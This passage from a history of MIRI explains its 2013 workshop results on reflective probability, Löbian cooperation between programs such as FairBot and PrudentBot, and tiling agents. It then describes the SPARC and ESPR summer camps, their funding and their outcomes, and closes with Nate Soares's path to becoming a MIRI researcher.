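The group still had to show that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. They matched each coherent function P with the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of P. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one P belongs to the set matched with it. This P assigns probability 1 to the true statements of this form about its own values, as the principle requires.

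A fixed-point theorem shows that something exists without giving a way to find it. In this case no program could compute P exactly. With such a program, one could go through all the sentences in turn and, for each one, add to the axioms either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first showed to have positive probability in combination with the earlier choices. This would mechanically extend PA to a complete and consistent theory, which logicians had long known to be impossible. A working AI would therefore need an approximation. The result also left open how an agent might use P to decide what to do.

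The group also showed that P cannot be certain that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. The earlier sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". The reflection principle makes P(G) equal to 1, so P is certain that P(G) < 1. If P were also certain that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle, it would be certain that if P(G) < 1, then P gives probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G. P would then be certain both that P(G) < 1 and that P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later forum post that grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein, strengthens this result by showing that P must give probability zero to being coherent and reflective, even though it is both.

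Under the definition of truth that MIRI announced, the sentence G also gives P an odd interpretation of the whole numbers. P is certain that P(G) is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99 and so on. No ordinary number satisfies all these conditions, so P gives all its weight to models of arithmetic that contain extra, infinitely large numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* explores a variant, based on an idea of Fallenstein's, in which probabilities have to add up correctly only over finitely many cases.

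In the same announcement, MIRI reported that the method also worked for set theory. Early set theorists had wanted a set for every property, but Bertrand Russell showed that this led to a contradiction, since the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself exactly when it doesn't. In a probabilistic version, the probability that x belongs to a set would equal the probability that x has the matching property. MIRI described this as a system strong enough for ordinary mathematics and promised a paper, but the people working on it thought it might easily fail. At the April 2013 workshop, participants found what MIRI called an improved version of the reflection principle.

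### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

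The result changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of the identity-checking program form such a pair. But this pair is fragile, as Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If one player adds a comment to the code, which doesn't affect how it runs, the two programs defect against each other.

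Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. At the April 2013 workshop, Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky developed programs that look for proofs instead. They started from earlier work by LaVictoire and from a theorem that Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft. The simplest of these programs is FairBot:

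FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots playing each other both find a proof and cooperate, although the definition also seems consistent with both finding no proof and defecting.

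1. Call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".
2. By the definition of FairBot, a proof of A makes FairBot 2 cooperate, so □A → B. In the same way □B → A. PA can prove both, since it only has to inspect the code.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program can find this proof, and both cooperate.

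This outcome depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate. Suppose two programs instead cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect. The same four steps, with defection in place of cooperation, show that they defect against each other.

Barasz and colleagues point out that the proof uses only what the programs do, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even rely on different formal systems, including ones that contradict each other, as long as both can prove every theorem of some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

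The group's main complaint about FairBot was that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. They saw this as a waste, and gave the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could in principle mutate into something much worse, and it "cooperates" by not doing so, but nobody would go out and infect their friends in return. The group therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

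- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes only because the test uses the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do and PA cannot. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would fail to cooperate even with a copy of itself.

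FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so each program gets 1 point. PA proves that DefectBot always defects, so if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. The table shows the points each program on the left earns in each pairing, using the payoffs above.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
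| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column. It still isn't the best possible program, because someone can write an opponent that rewards or punishes any feature. The group's example was TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 1. The group considered several definitions of the best program and found problems with all of them.

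They proved more about what they called modal agents, programs whose choice depends only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler programs. The outcome between any two modal agents can be calculated in provability logic, the branch of logic that deals with □, and two of them wrote a computer program to check the results this way. The group also proved that PrudentBot needs its test against a third party. Suppose a modal agent's choice depends only on how its opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, so the agent must treat FairBot and CooperateBot the same way and cooperate with both.

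The group answered "in a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Real players don't have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code, and the search for proofs could take impossibly long. The group used already known versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to argue that a FairBot with a large enough limit would still cooperate with its copy. Critch, who attended the April and July workshops, later proved a more general version for programs with limited resources.

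### Why a program cannot approve a successor like itself

The Löbian obstacle concerns a program that rewrites itself or builds other programs. Suppose program A may act only after proving in system S that the act is safe, and is considering whether to build B, a faster program that will follow the same rule with the same system. A cannot list everything B will do, since there would be little point in building B if A could. So A has to reason in general terms that B will act only if S proves the act safe, that whatever S proves is true, and that whatever B does will therefore be safe.

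The middle step is □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that a certain act of B's is safe. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for acts it already proves safe. So to approve B, A would have to check all of B's possible acts beforehand. A faces the same difficulty if it builds nothing and keeps running, because it then has to rely on proofs it will find later.

A could avoid this problem by giving B a weaker system. If A's axioms include the claim that everything S proves is true, A can approve a successor that uses S. But S has no such axiom about itself, so B has to give its own successor an even weaker system. A program that starts with a hundred such axioms, each about the system below it, can begin a chain of a hundred successors, but the last one can't approve another. MIRI wanted tiling agents that would approve successors as strong as themselves without limit.

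Requiring a proof of safety for every proposed change, as some readers of MIRI's work suggested in reply, would rule out the whole class of changes a designer would most want, even when they are safe. In these changes, a program hands over to something that reasons as well as it does or better.

Fallenstein's approach, parametric polymorphism, is named after a programming term for code that works the same way for any type of data. The system contains a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number. It replaces the forbidden axiom "if I prove φ, then φ is true" with a slightly weaker one: if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

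This axiom is safe to add. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything the system proves is true. If everything the system proves is true when κ is some number n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1, and so is everything that follows from it. By induction, everything the system proves is true when κ is any ordinary whole number.

It helps most with goals that extend over time. Suppose A may act only if it proves that things will stay safe for κ steps, and it hands over to B after one step. B follows the same rule, so it will act only if it proves that things will stay safe for κ steps from the handover. From this, A may conclude that they will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. With the one step A controls itself, that makes the κ steps A's rule requires. B can approve its own successor in the same way, without a weaker system. Since κ could be any number, A's proof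 holds for a thousand steps or a trillion.

The method works because the guarantee shrinks by one with each step. It suits a goal such as "stay safe for this many steps" better than "achieve this eventually", which doesn't divide into steps in the same way. According to MIRI, participants in the April 2013 workshop improved on Fallenstein's version. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle and the partial solutions in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which MIRI published on its website. Yudkowsky's Less Wrong post about the paper received 259 comments.

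Early in 2013 MIRI suggested that probabilities might get round Löb's theorem as they had got round Tarski's, but nobody had yet tried it. One reader of *Some MIRI workshop stuff*, a participant's notes on a 2013 workshop, was suspicious of any claim that probabilities could succeed where certainty had failed. He compared Löb's theorem to Russell's paradox, where the answer that feels right is also provably wrong. The later results partly support him. Christiano's P can describe its own values almost exactly, but it cannot give any probability to being coherent and reflective. A program deciding whether to build a successor that relies on P would need to know whether P has those properties.

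Researchers still disagree about how much the obstacle matters. One reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a more recent call for people to work on tiling agents, thought the research was important for AI systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. But he was more enthusiastic about systems whose designers keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed, since this might make it easier to prove things about their behaviour.

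### Learning from examples in mathematics

In July 2013 the participants turned to logical uncertainty. Logicians classify statements about numbers partly by how they could be checked. A Π1 ("pi-one") statement claims that every number passes a test a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a computer will eventually find an exception, but no amount of checking can prove it true. A Π2 statement claims that for every number there is another number such that the pair passes such a test. The twin prime conjecture, for example, claims that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. Checking cannot settle this either way, since a long stretch without a pair might always end with one.

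The natural goal for a reasoner that learns from examples was a rule whose probabilities approach 1 for every true Π1 statement. According to MIRI, the workshop's main result was that such a rule can give some true Π2 statements a probability that approaches 0.

One can prove a theorem of this kind with the diagonal lemma. Suppose that a program produces better and better estimates, that the estimates for each statement converge, and that the limits are coherent and equal 1 for every true Π1 statement. The lemma gives a statement H equivalent to the claim that for every number k, the program's estimate for H is below 1/k at some stage after the kth. This claim is Π2, since one can check the estimate at any stage by running the program.

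If H were false, then for some k the estimate for H would never fall below 1/k after stage k. That would be a true Π1 statement, so its probability would approach 1. But it implies that H is false, so the probability of H would approach 0 and the estimate would eventually fall below 1/k, which is a contradiction. So H is true. The estimates for H therefore fall below every 1/k at some stage, and since they converge, their limit is 0.

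A probability of zero is a serious error because, under the usual rule for learning from evidence, it stays at zero whatever the reasoner observes. Intuitively, learning Π1 statements should also cause trouble here. Every long stretch without a twin prime looks like good evidence for the Π1 statement that there are no more of them, and the rule has to give such statements high probability when they are true. However, H is an artificial statement about the program itself, so the theorem doesn't mean that every such rule would give probability zero to the twin prime conjecture, or to any other statement that mathematicians care about.

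Five months later the December workshop returned to the problem, and several participants tried to find a better starting distribution, or prior. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives an example in which Demski's proposal, the best available at the time, fails. Suppose a reasoner learns that a property Q holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100, and has to judge how likely it is to hold for one particular number in that range. The number is the last hundred digits before the decimal point of π × 7^(7^(7^7)). Nobody can work this out, and there is no reason to think the number unusual, so the sensible probability is 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5.

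This happens because Demski's prior comes from a process that assembles a theory at random. It draws sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely, and keeps those consistent with what it already has. The number in the example has a short description, so the process is likely to draw either "Q holds for this number" or "Q does not hold for this number" early on, and the two are almost equally likely. The fact about 90 per cent of the numbers hardly affects the choice, because the enormous number of other cases can make up the right total either way. One reader responded that early proposals of this kind dealt with what a reasoner can prove and never included generalising from a pattern.

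The seven short papers from December covered this subject and Löb's theorem. The probability problem remained open until MIRI's researchers proposed a method called logical induction in 2016.

### How mathematicians outside MIRI responded

Baez, a guest at the December workshop, also took an interest in the work on truth. The draft defined a coherent P by three axioms: the addition rule, probability 1 for tautologies and probability 0 for contradictions. Baez thought the axiom about contradictions was unnecessary. So did Soares, until Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, helped him see that the axioms didn't require logically equivalent sentences to have the same probability. Readers of Soares's walkthrough then tried to prove that "p and q" always has the same probability as "q and p", and concluded that this doesn't follow from the axioms as written.

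One of them worked out that the draft could be repaired by assuming that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and that Baez would then be right. If q is a contradiction, the addition rule gives P(q) = P(q and q) + P(q and not q). Both sentences on the right are equivalent to q, so P(q) = 2P(q), and P(q) must be 0. The gap was easy to fix and didn't threaten the main theorem, but it was the sort of thing Muehlhauser had in mind when he reported that strong researchers found MIRI's writing hard to follow or not formal enough.

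Christiano presented the result at Harvard's logic seminar on 15 October 2013 (MIRI, *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, 2013). The paper remained a draft for a long time. Academic work on probability and self-reference cited the early version from MIRI's website, and the paper was still under revision when the later work on finite additivity appeared. Demski first described the July result on Π1 and Π2 statements briefly in a blog post, with a fuller account to follow.

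The work on cooperation reached an academic audience sooner. Barasz and colleagues posted their paper online in January 2014, and a version appeared that year at a workshop of AAAI, a leading artificial intelligence conference. Critch's theorem about programs with limited resources came out in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). One likely reason the cooperation work found academic readers sooner is that economists and computer scientists had been studying programs that read each other's code for thirty years, so the group had a literature to cite and a known problem to improve on.

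Researchers outside MIRI have continued to use the argument about FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on how AI agents can respond to each other's policies, includes it in an appendix as a worked example of program equilibrium. The appendix contains a proof, using Löb's theorem, that two FairBots cooperate, and an analysis of whether either player could gain by submitting another program. With the payoffs used here, a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 point instead of 2, because FairBot finds no proof that the program cooperates and so defects.

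## Summer camps for olympiad students, from 2012

MIRI's workshops were for adults who could already do research. People from the same circle also ran the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp in California for teenagers with exceptional mathematical ability. SPARC first met in 2012, three months before the first research workshop, and has run every year since. Its European offshoot now organises several camps a year in Europe and Asia.

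### How SPARC began

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser listed SPARC among the projects the Singularity Institute was already working on, at a cost of roughly $30,000. He said the camp would have no classes on existential risk (risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future). He expected it to draw young talent towards "efficient altruism in general". Members of this movement, now called effective altruism, try to work out how they can do the most good and then do it.

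One reader asked why SPARC would be more effective than Ross and PROMYS, two established American summer programmes in mathematics. Someone from the institute's side replied that those programmes didn't teach what SPARC would teach and didn't put students "into contact with us". This suggests that from the beginning the organisers cared about meeting these students as well as teaching them. The reader objected that the existing camps had very good teachers, long experience and more money, so the institute might do better to leave the mathematics teaching to them and approach some of their students a few years later.

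The first camp took place at the University of California, Berkeley, from 6 to 13 August 2012. The organisers mailed invitations to students they particularly wanted, and said this had brought in as many top students as they could take. The blog of Art of Problem Solving, a company well known to contest students, also advertised the camp that April, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which Issa Rice began.

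*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) names five founders of the camp: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang had all competed at the IMO. Steinhardt was a doctoral student in AI at Stanford, and Zhang in mathematics at MIT. Critch described the 2013 camp as the work of Christiano, Steinhardt and CFAR. He listed himself, Zhang and Nisan Stiennon, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, as additional instructors.

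CFAR was SPARC's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and managed money for the camp, which had no legal organisation of its own. For the first camp, the organisers built courses around things they wished they had known at school and borrowed material from CFAR's workshops. They did most of the work as volunteers. In 2016 SPARC still had no full-time staff, and Salamon, a CFAR employee, was the only founder who was paid, though she spent little more time on the camp than the others.

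A former student later wrote, in *SPARC applications are now live*, that people around CFAR had started the camp to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its focus had since widened. This account fits Muehlhauser's post, except that he had ruled out teaching about existential risk. The organisers seem to have hoped at first that an interest in reasoning and doing good would lead students to existential risk.

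### Students and classes

Critch wrote that the camp was for students with "top national rankings on mathematics competitions". By 2018 the founders were inviting 30 to 35 students a year, most of whom had won mathematics or computing olympiads. Some had also attended the United States' olympiad training camp. Applicants did not need letters of recommendation, and SPARC paid for students' food and lodging. The camp lasted eight days in 2012 and thirteen days each year from 2013 to 2016. Zhang, who became its director, told Davey that he and his colleagues had also tried admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, who he said "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have".

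Critch listed three teaching objectives for 2013. The instructors wanted to teach:

- mathematical tools for large decisions, such as how to judge a public policy or a charity
- the habit of noticing standard errors of judgement in oneself and others
- personal productivity and social skills, so that students could work in teams on important problems

Chen attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he wrote that it looked on paper like a mathematics or computer science camp, but that there were also classes on posture, on expanding one's comfort zone (he learnt to climb trees), and on "aversion factoring", in which a student asks why they keep avoiding something, such as exercise, and then tries to remove the cause.

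SPARC connects mathematics with everyday judgement in classes such as Superforecasting. According to SPARC's *Student life*, students in the class learn to use Bayes's rule outside probability theory, to match their confidence to the evidence, and to make more accurate predictions. To update a belief with Bayes's rule, one multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

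For example, suppose a student thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a friend will finish a project on time. The friend then produces a first draft on schedule. If people who finish on time are three times as likely to do this as people who don't, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Forecasters often score their predictions with a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance, someone who says 70 per cent can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 90 per cent can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Overconfidence therefore raises the average penalty, even though the person who says 90 per cent does better each time the event happens. Chen listed the ability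 to tell 90 per cent confidence from 70 per cent among the things SPARC had taught him.

Classes have six to eight students, and most are discussions. The founders thought that conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, so they set aside time for group discussions and for students to talk with staff one to one. In 2017 they made half the classes optional at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff, but students still attended them.

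### How much of the teaching concerned AI

AI became a larger part of the camp after 2015. Chen's account covers the years up to 2015, and his long list of what he learned includes game theory, expected value, saving time and taking notes, but not AI, though this is only one student's list. He added in 2018 that SPARC had changed direction substantially since his time there.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded the camp a grant, with Steinhardt as principal investigator. The proposal, which appears in the institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023), argued that AI's effect on society would depend partly on what kind of people built it. It promised a programme for "extraordinarily gifted" students with an emphasis on AI, on correcting biases, and on choosing a career with a large positive impact, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration".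 Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society.

The instructors taught more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. Steinhardt taught machine learning and TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, taught optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best values for a model's parameters. Michael Webb taught long-term thinking about AI and automation. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) also lists a SPARC course on inference in graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other.

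If "more than ten" is the total for both summers, there were five or six AI classes a year. The camp's present timetable has three seminars on most mornings, or around 25 in all, not counting electives. With a similar timetable in 2016, AI would have taken up perhaps a fifth of the seminars, and much of that was ordinary machine learning that a university might teach. None of the classes Davey names covered the logic and decision theory studied at MIRI's workshops, although Christiano and Critch had attended some of those workshops and could have taught both subjects.

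Zhang said that the instructors had many conversations with students about effective altruism but didn't push them to join the movement or to work in AI. He said the official aim was to produce future leaders "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law". Muehlhauser's 2012 plan for a Friendly AI team was much narrower. SPARC's proposal to the Future of Life Institute was somewhere between the two, with AI safety research as a primary consideration in a course that also covered reasoning and careers in general.

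### Who paid, and why

The Future of Life Institute's grant was $88,050 over three years. Most of the later money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that began as a project of GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, who had sharply criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, was one of Open Philanthropy's founders.

| Date | Funder | Camp | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | SPARC | $88,050 | Three years |
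| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $304,000 | Two years |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | EuroSPARC | $120,000 | One summer |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | $340,000 | Two years |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $560,000 | Two years |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $700,000 | Two years |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $180,000 | Final grant |

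Open Philanthropy's four grants to SPARC total $1,744,000, about twenty times what the Future of Life Institute gave. The first grant changed the scale of the camp, which had a budget of about $90,000 in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) explains that the money would pay for alumni events, students' travel and half the salary of a full-time logistics manager, with CFAR paying the other half. Steinhardt, who raised money from companies, said that SPARC could not otherwise afford its share of the salary.

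Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because its staff thought highly of several instructors and the students' backgrounds showed that the camp attracted unusual talent. The staff hoped SPARC would make these students more aware of effective altruism and the risks from advanced AI. A logistics manager would also free people such as Christiano and Steinhardt for work Open Philanthropy considered important.

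SPARC was only a few years old and its students were still at school, so Open Philanthropy found it difficult to assess what the camp had achieved. It relied on its impressions of the instructors and conversations with contacts who knew the camp. Its main reservation was that the new manager would work for CFAR, because it doubted that CFAR was well managed. *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*, on a separate Open Philanthropy grant of $1,035,000 that July, described CFAR's management and operations as below the standard Open Philanthropy normally expected of grantees. When it later renewed that support, Open Philanthropy reported that CFAR had largely met its milestones for improvement.

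In 2016 Open Philanthropy also listed five questions to ask SPARC afterwards: who the new manager was, who supervised this person and how well, what the manager made possible, how much of the founders' time this saved, and how much money SPARC raised from companies. None was about what became of the students, although Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly in the hope of influencing them.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $560,000 over two years, again hoping to broaden the horizons of students with "extremely high potential". It added $700,000 in 2022, saying that SPARC could encourage students to take up projects in effective altruism and in reducing global catastrophic risks (*Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, 2022). The last grant, of $180,000, went to SPARC instead of CFAR because the camp had become a separate nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC —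 General Support* (2024) calls it an "exit grant", the foundation's term for money that helps an organisation adjust to the end of the foundation's funding.

### EuroSPARC and ESPR

The $120,000 in the table for July 2016 was part of Open Philanthropy's larger grant to CFAR. It paid for EuroSPARC, an eight-day trial camp in Europe that summer with ten instructors and about twenty students. Open Philanthropy thought the camp was unlikely to go ahead without this money. Unlike most of SPARC's founders, EuroSPARC's instructors were paid, which helps explain the cost of about $6,000 per student.

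The camp moved to Britain in 2017 and became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Its announcement, *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* (2017), invited students aged 16 to 19 from anywhere in the world to a college near London, with free tuition, meals and lodging. CFAR sponsored the camp. The curriculum included AI, mathematics, cognitive science and social analysis. Davey's article, published a year later, describes ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk", but the announcement did not mention AI risk. The organisers may have cared more about the subject than their advertisement implied, or Davey's article may have overstated its place in the camp.

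Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* describes ESPR as a two-week camp for about 40 students. Open Philanthropy hoped the camp would orient them towards problems the funder considered important. *European Summer Program on Rationality*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, puts Open Philanthropy's total support for ESPR at $510,000 as of July 2022. The two grants in the table come to $460,000, so the total includes at least $50,000 in other Open Philanthropy funding.

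In May 2019 CFAR announced that ESPR would become a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit, who ran that August's camp. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, its operations moved to a new legal entity in the Czech Republic. The team later took the name FABRIC and set up more camps, including one in Asia and WARP, which it runs jointly with SPARC. FABRIC's main funder is Carina Initiatives. According to *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, ESPR ran two camps in Oxford one year and accepted applicants up to the age of 20.

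FABRIC now has a separate camp for AI, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists both camps for that summer in Somerset, in the west of England. ESPR, from 26 July to 5 August, covered game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, communication and cognitive science as well as AI. At PAIR, from 22 August to 1 September, students aged 16 to 21 studied how current AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind, and how the two are related. Students could apply for both camps but attend only one. Those mainly interested in AI can now choose a camp that is openly about it, whereas SPARC's first students came to a camp on reasoning whose organisers had AI in mind.

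Most students at these camps are minors, and many travel alone from abroad. ESPR tells parents that a team member meets every minor at the airport and that some staff are certified in first aid and crisis intervention. It doesn't admit anyone under 16 because of venue restrictions.

In September 2018, while CFAR was still responsible for both SPARC and ESPR, it disbanded a volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni. The council had made poor decisions in a case involving allegations of sexual harassment against a member of CFAR's wider community. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, then CFAR's executive director, took responsibility for not giving the council enough resources and supervision, and apologised to the people involved and to the alumni network. The timeline of CFAR's history that quotes his statement does not connect the case with either camp.

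### SPARC today

SPARC now lasts about ten days and takes roughly 30 students. In 2024 it met at California State University, East Bay, from 21 to 31 July, according to SPARC's *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*. Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing of student programmes, gives the same campus for 2026, from 22 July to 1 August. In their appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the organisers still describe the students as talented in mathematics and science, but only three in a recent year had been to the IMO.

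The appeal describes the AI teaching as "AI literacy (more safety oriented)". The AI safety instructors have worked at MATS, which trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors, or at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Other staff work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and at Hudson River Trading. Visitors from Anthropic, the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Citadel give talks, and a former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets. Students also learn type theory, topology and statistics, and compete in a "Fermithon", a contest in quick numerical estimates.

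Trading firms have also become important to the camp's finances. The organisers reported $120,000 from "quant sponsors", firms that use mathematics to trade in financial markets, and said they did not want to depend on these sponsors alone. Muehlhauser had seen hedge funds as rivals for talent. Similar firms now help pay for a camp that introduces gifted students to AI safety, presumably in part because they would like to hire some of the students.

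SPARC costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year, or up to about $450 per student per day, so the sponsors could cover most of the basic cost. The 2026 appeal was for extra money for students' own projects during and after the camp. At earlier camps, students had built a zip line to carry food between buildings, written software for a real-life version of a Minecraft chase game and made what the organisers called the largest origami dragon in the world. SPARC had also helped former students run mathematics competitions at their colleges.

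### What is known about the results

The evidence that SPARC or ESPR changed anyone's career consists mostly of statements by people who run the camps. Around 2015, Critch wrote in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising* that "SPARC is actually working". He had seen former students form and join groups at MIT and Harvard concerned with effective altruism, the future of humanity and the survival of life. He gave no numbers, and he was asking for donations. His observation suggests that some students stayed interested in what they had heard at the camp, but many of the strongest American olympiad students go to MIT and Harvard anyway, so some of them might have met such groups without SPARC.

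In 2018 Zhang said that a few former students interested in AI had founded AlphaSheets, a company that made programmable spreadsheets for finance, and that others were running a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. He expected most effects to be less tangible and compared the groups of former students to "little sparks" that might turn into anything. The organisers now mention alumni who have founded valuable companies or published notable research, but do not name them or say how many work on AI. ESPR says its almost 400 alumni, most still at university or younger, compose music, found startups, research AI, write science fiction and prove theorems.

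Chen wrote the most detailed account by a former student. He estimated that perhaps a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from SPARC. He valued the other students as much as the classes, because it is hard to keep reflecting on one's life without people who do the same. When he reread this in 2018, he thought it was much less accurate, partly because his own views had changed. Grossman returned as a staff member, which also suggests that some students valued the camp. Neither case shows that SPARC led anyone to work on alignment.

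CFAR's 2015 longitudinal study covered people at its ordinary workshops. For the camps, neither the organisers' statements nor Open Philanthropy's grant pages compare former students with similar teenagers who did not attend. That comparison matters because the organisers choose students who are already exceptional, and the students choose to spend part of their summer on rationality. Even if a large share of them later worked on AI safety, measuring the camp's effect would require knowing how many would have done so without it.

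SPARC's records might provide a fair comparison, since some students the organisers wanted presumably could not come. In 2012, for example, the camp's dates overlapped with the last week of three other mathematics camps. If students who missed SPARC for such reasons later took up alignment research about as often as those who attended, the camp probably had little effect on their careers. But with 30 students a year and a rare outcome, the organisers would need to follow both groups for many years to learn much from the comparison.

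## From workshop guest to MIRI researcher, 2014–2017

Students who took an interest in AI safety at SPARC in 2012 were still years away from doing research on it, but adults could start sooner. In the spring of 2014 MIRI hired two of its workshop guests, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as its first full-time researchers besides Yudkowsky. Over the next three years it set up a study guide, local reading groups, short workshops for newcomers and a summer programme for others who wanted to become researchers. In 2016 Soares and four others who had come to MIRI in these years wrote *Logical Induction*, which gave the most complete answer so far to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

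### Nate Soares's eighteen weeks

Soares described his path to MIRI in his essay *On saving the world*. He wrote that he grew up in a village of about 1,200 people and decided at fourteen to save the world, by which he meant designing a better system of government. He chose not to study mathematics because he thought he would need charisma, political connections and an understanding of how governments work. He earned degrees in computer science and economics, tried to start three technology companies, and became a programmer at Google in Seattle.

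While building a website about clear thinking, Soares kept finding essays by Yudkowsky on Less Wrong that made the same points better than he could. The essays led him to the argument about an intelligence explosion. Soares knew he was likely to be biased towards the views of the person who introduced him to the subject, so he spent months reconsidering how best to improve the world. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

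He had taken only two university mathematics courses, multivariable calculus and real analysis, though he had won some regional contests at school. From 11 August to 12 December 2013 he studied for 30 to 40 hours a week on top of his job, except in November, when he was also writing a novel. He read all or part of seven textbooks, on subjects including set theory, category theory, model theory, computability and provability logic, and wrote summaries of MIRI's papers. He put the total at slightly less than 500 hours. He said two of the books, both on psychology, turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research.

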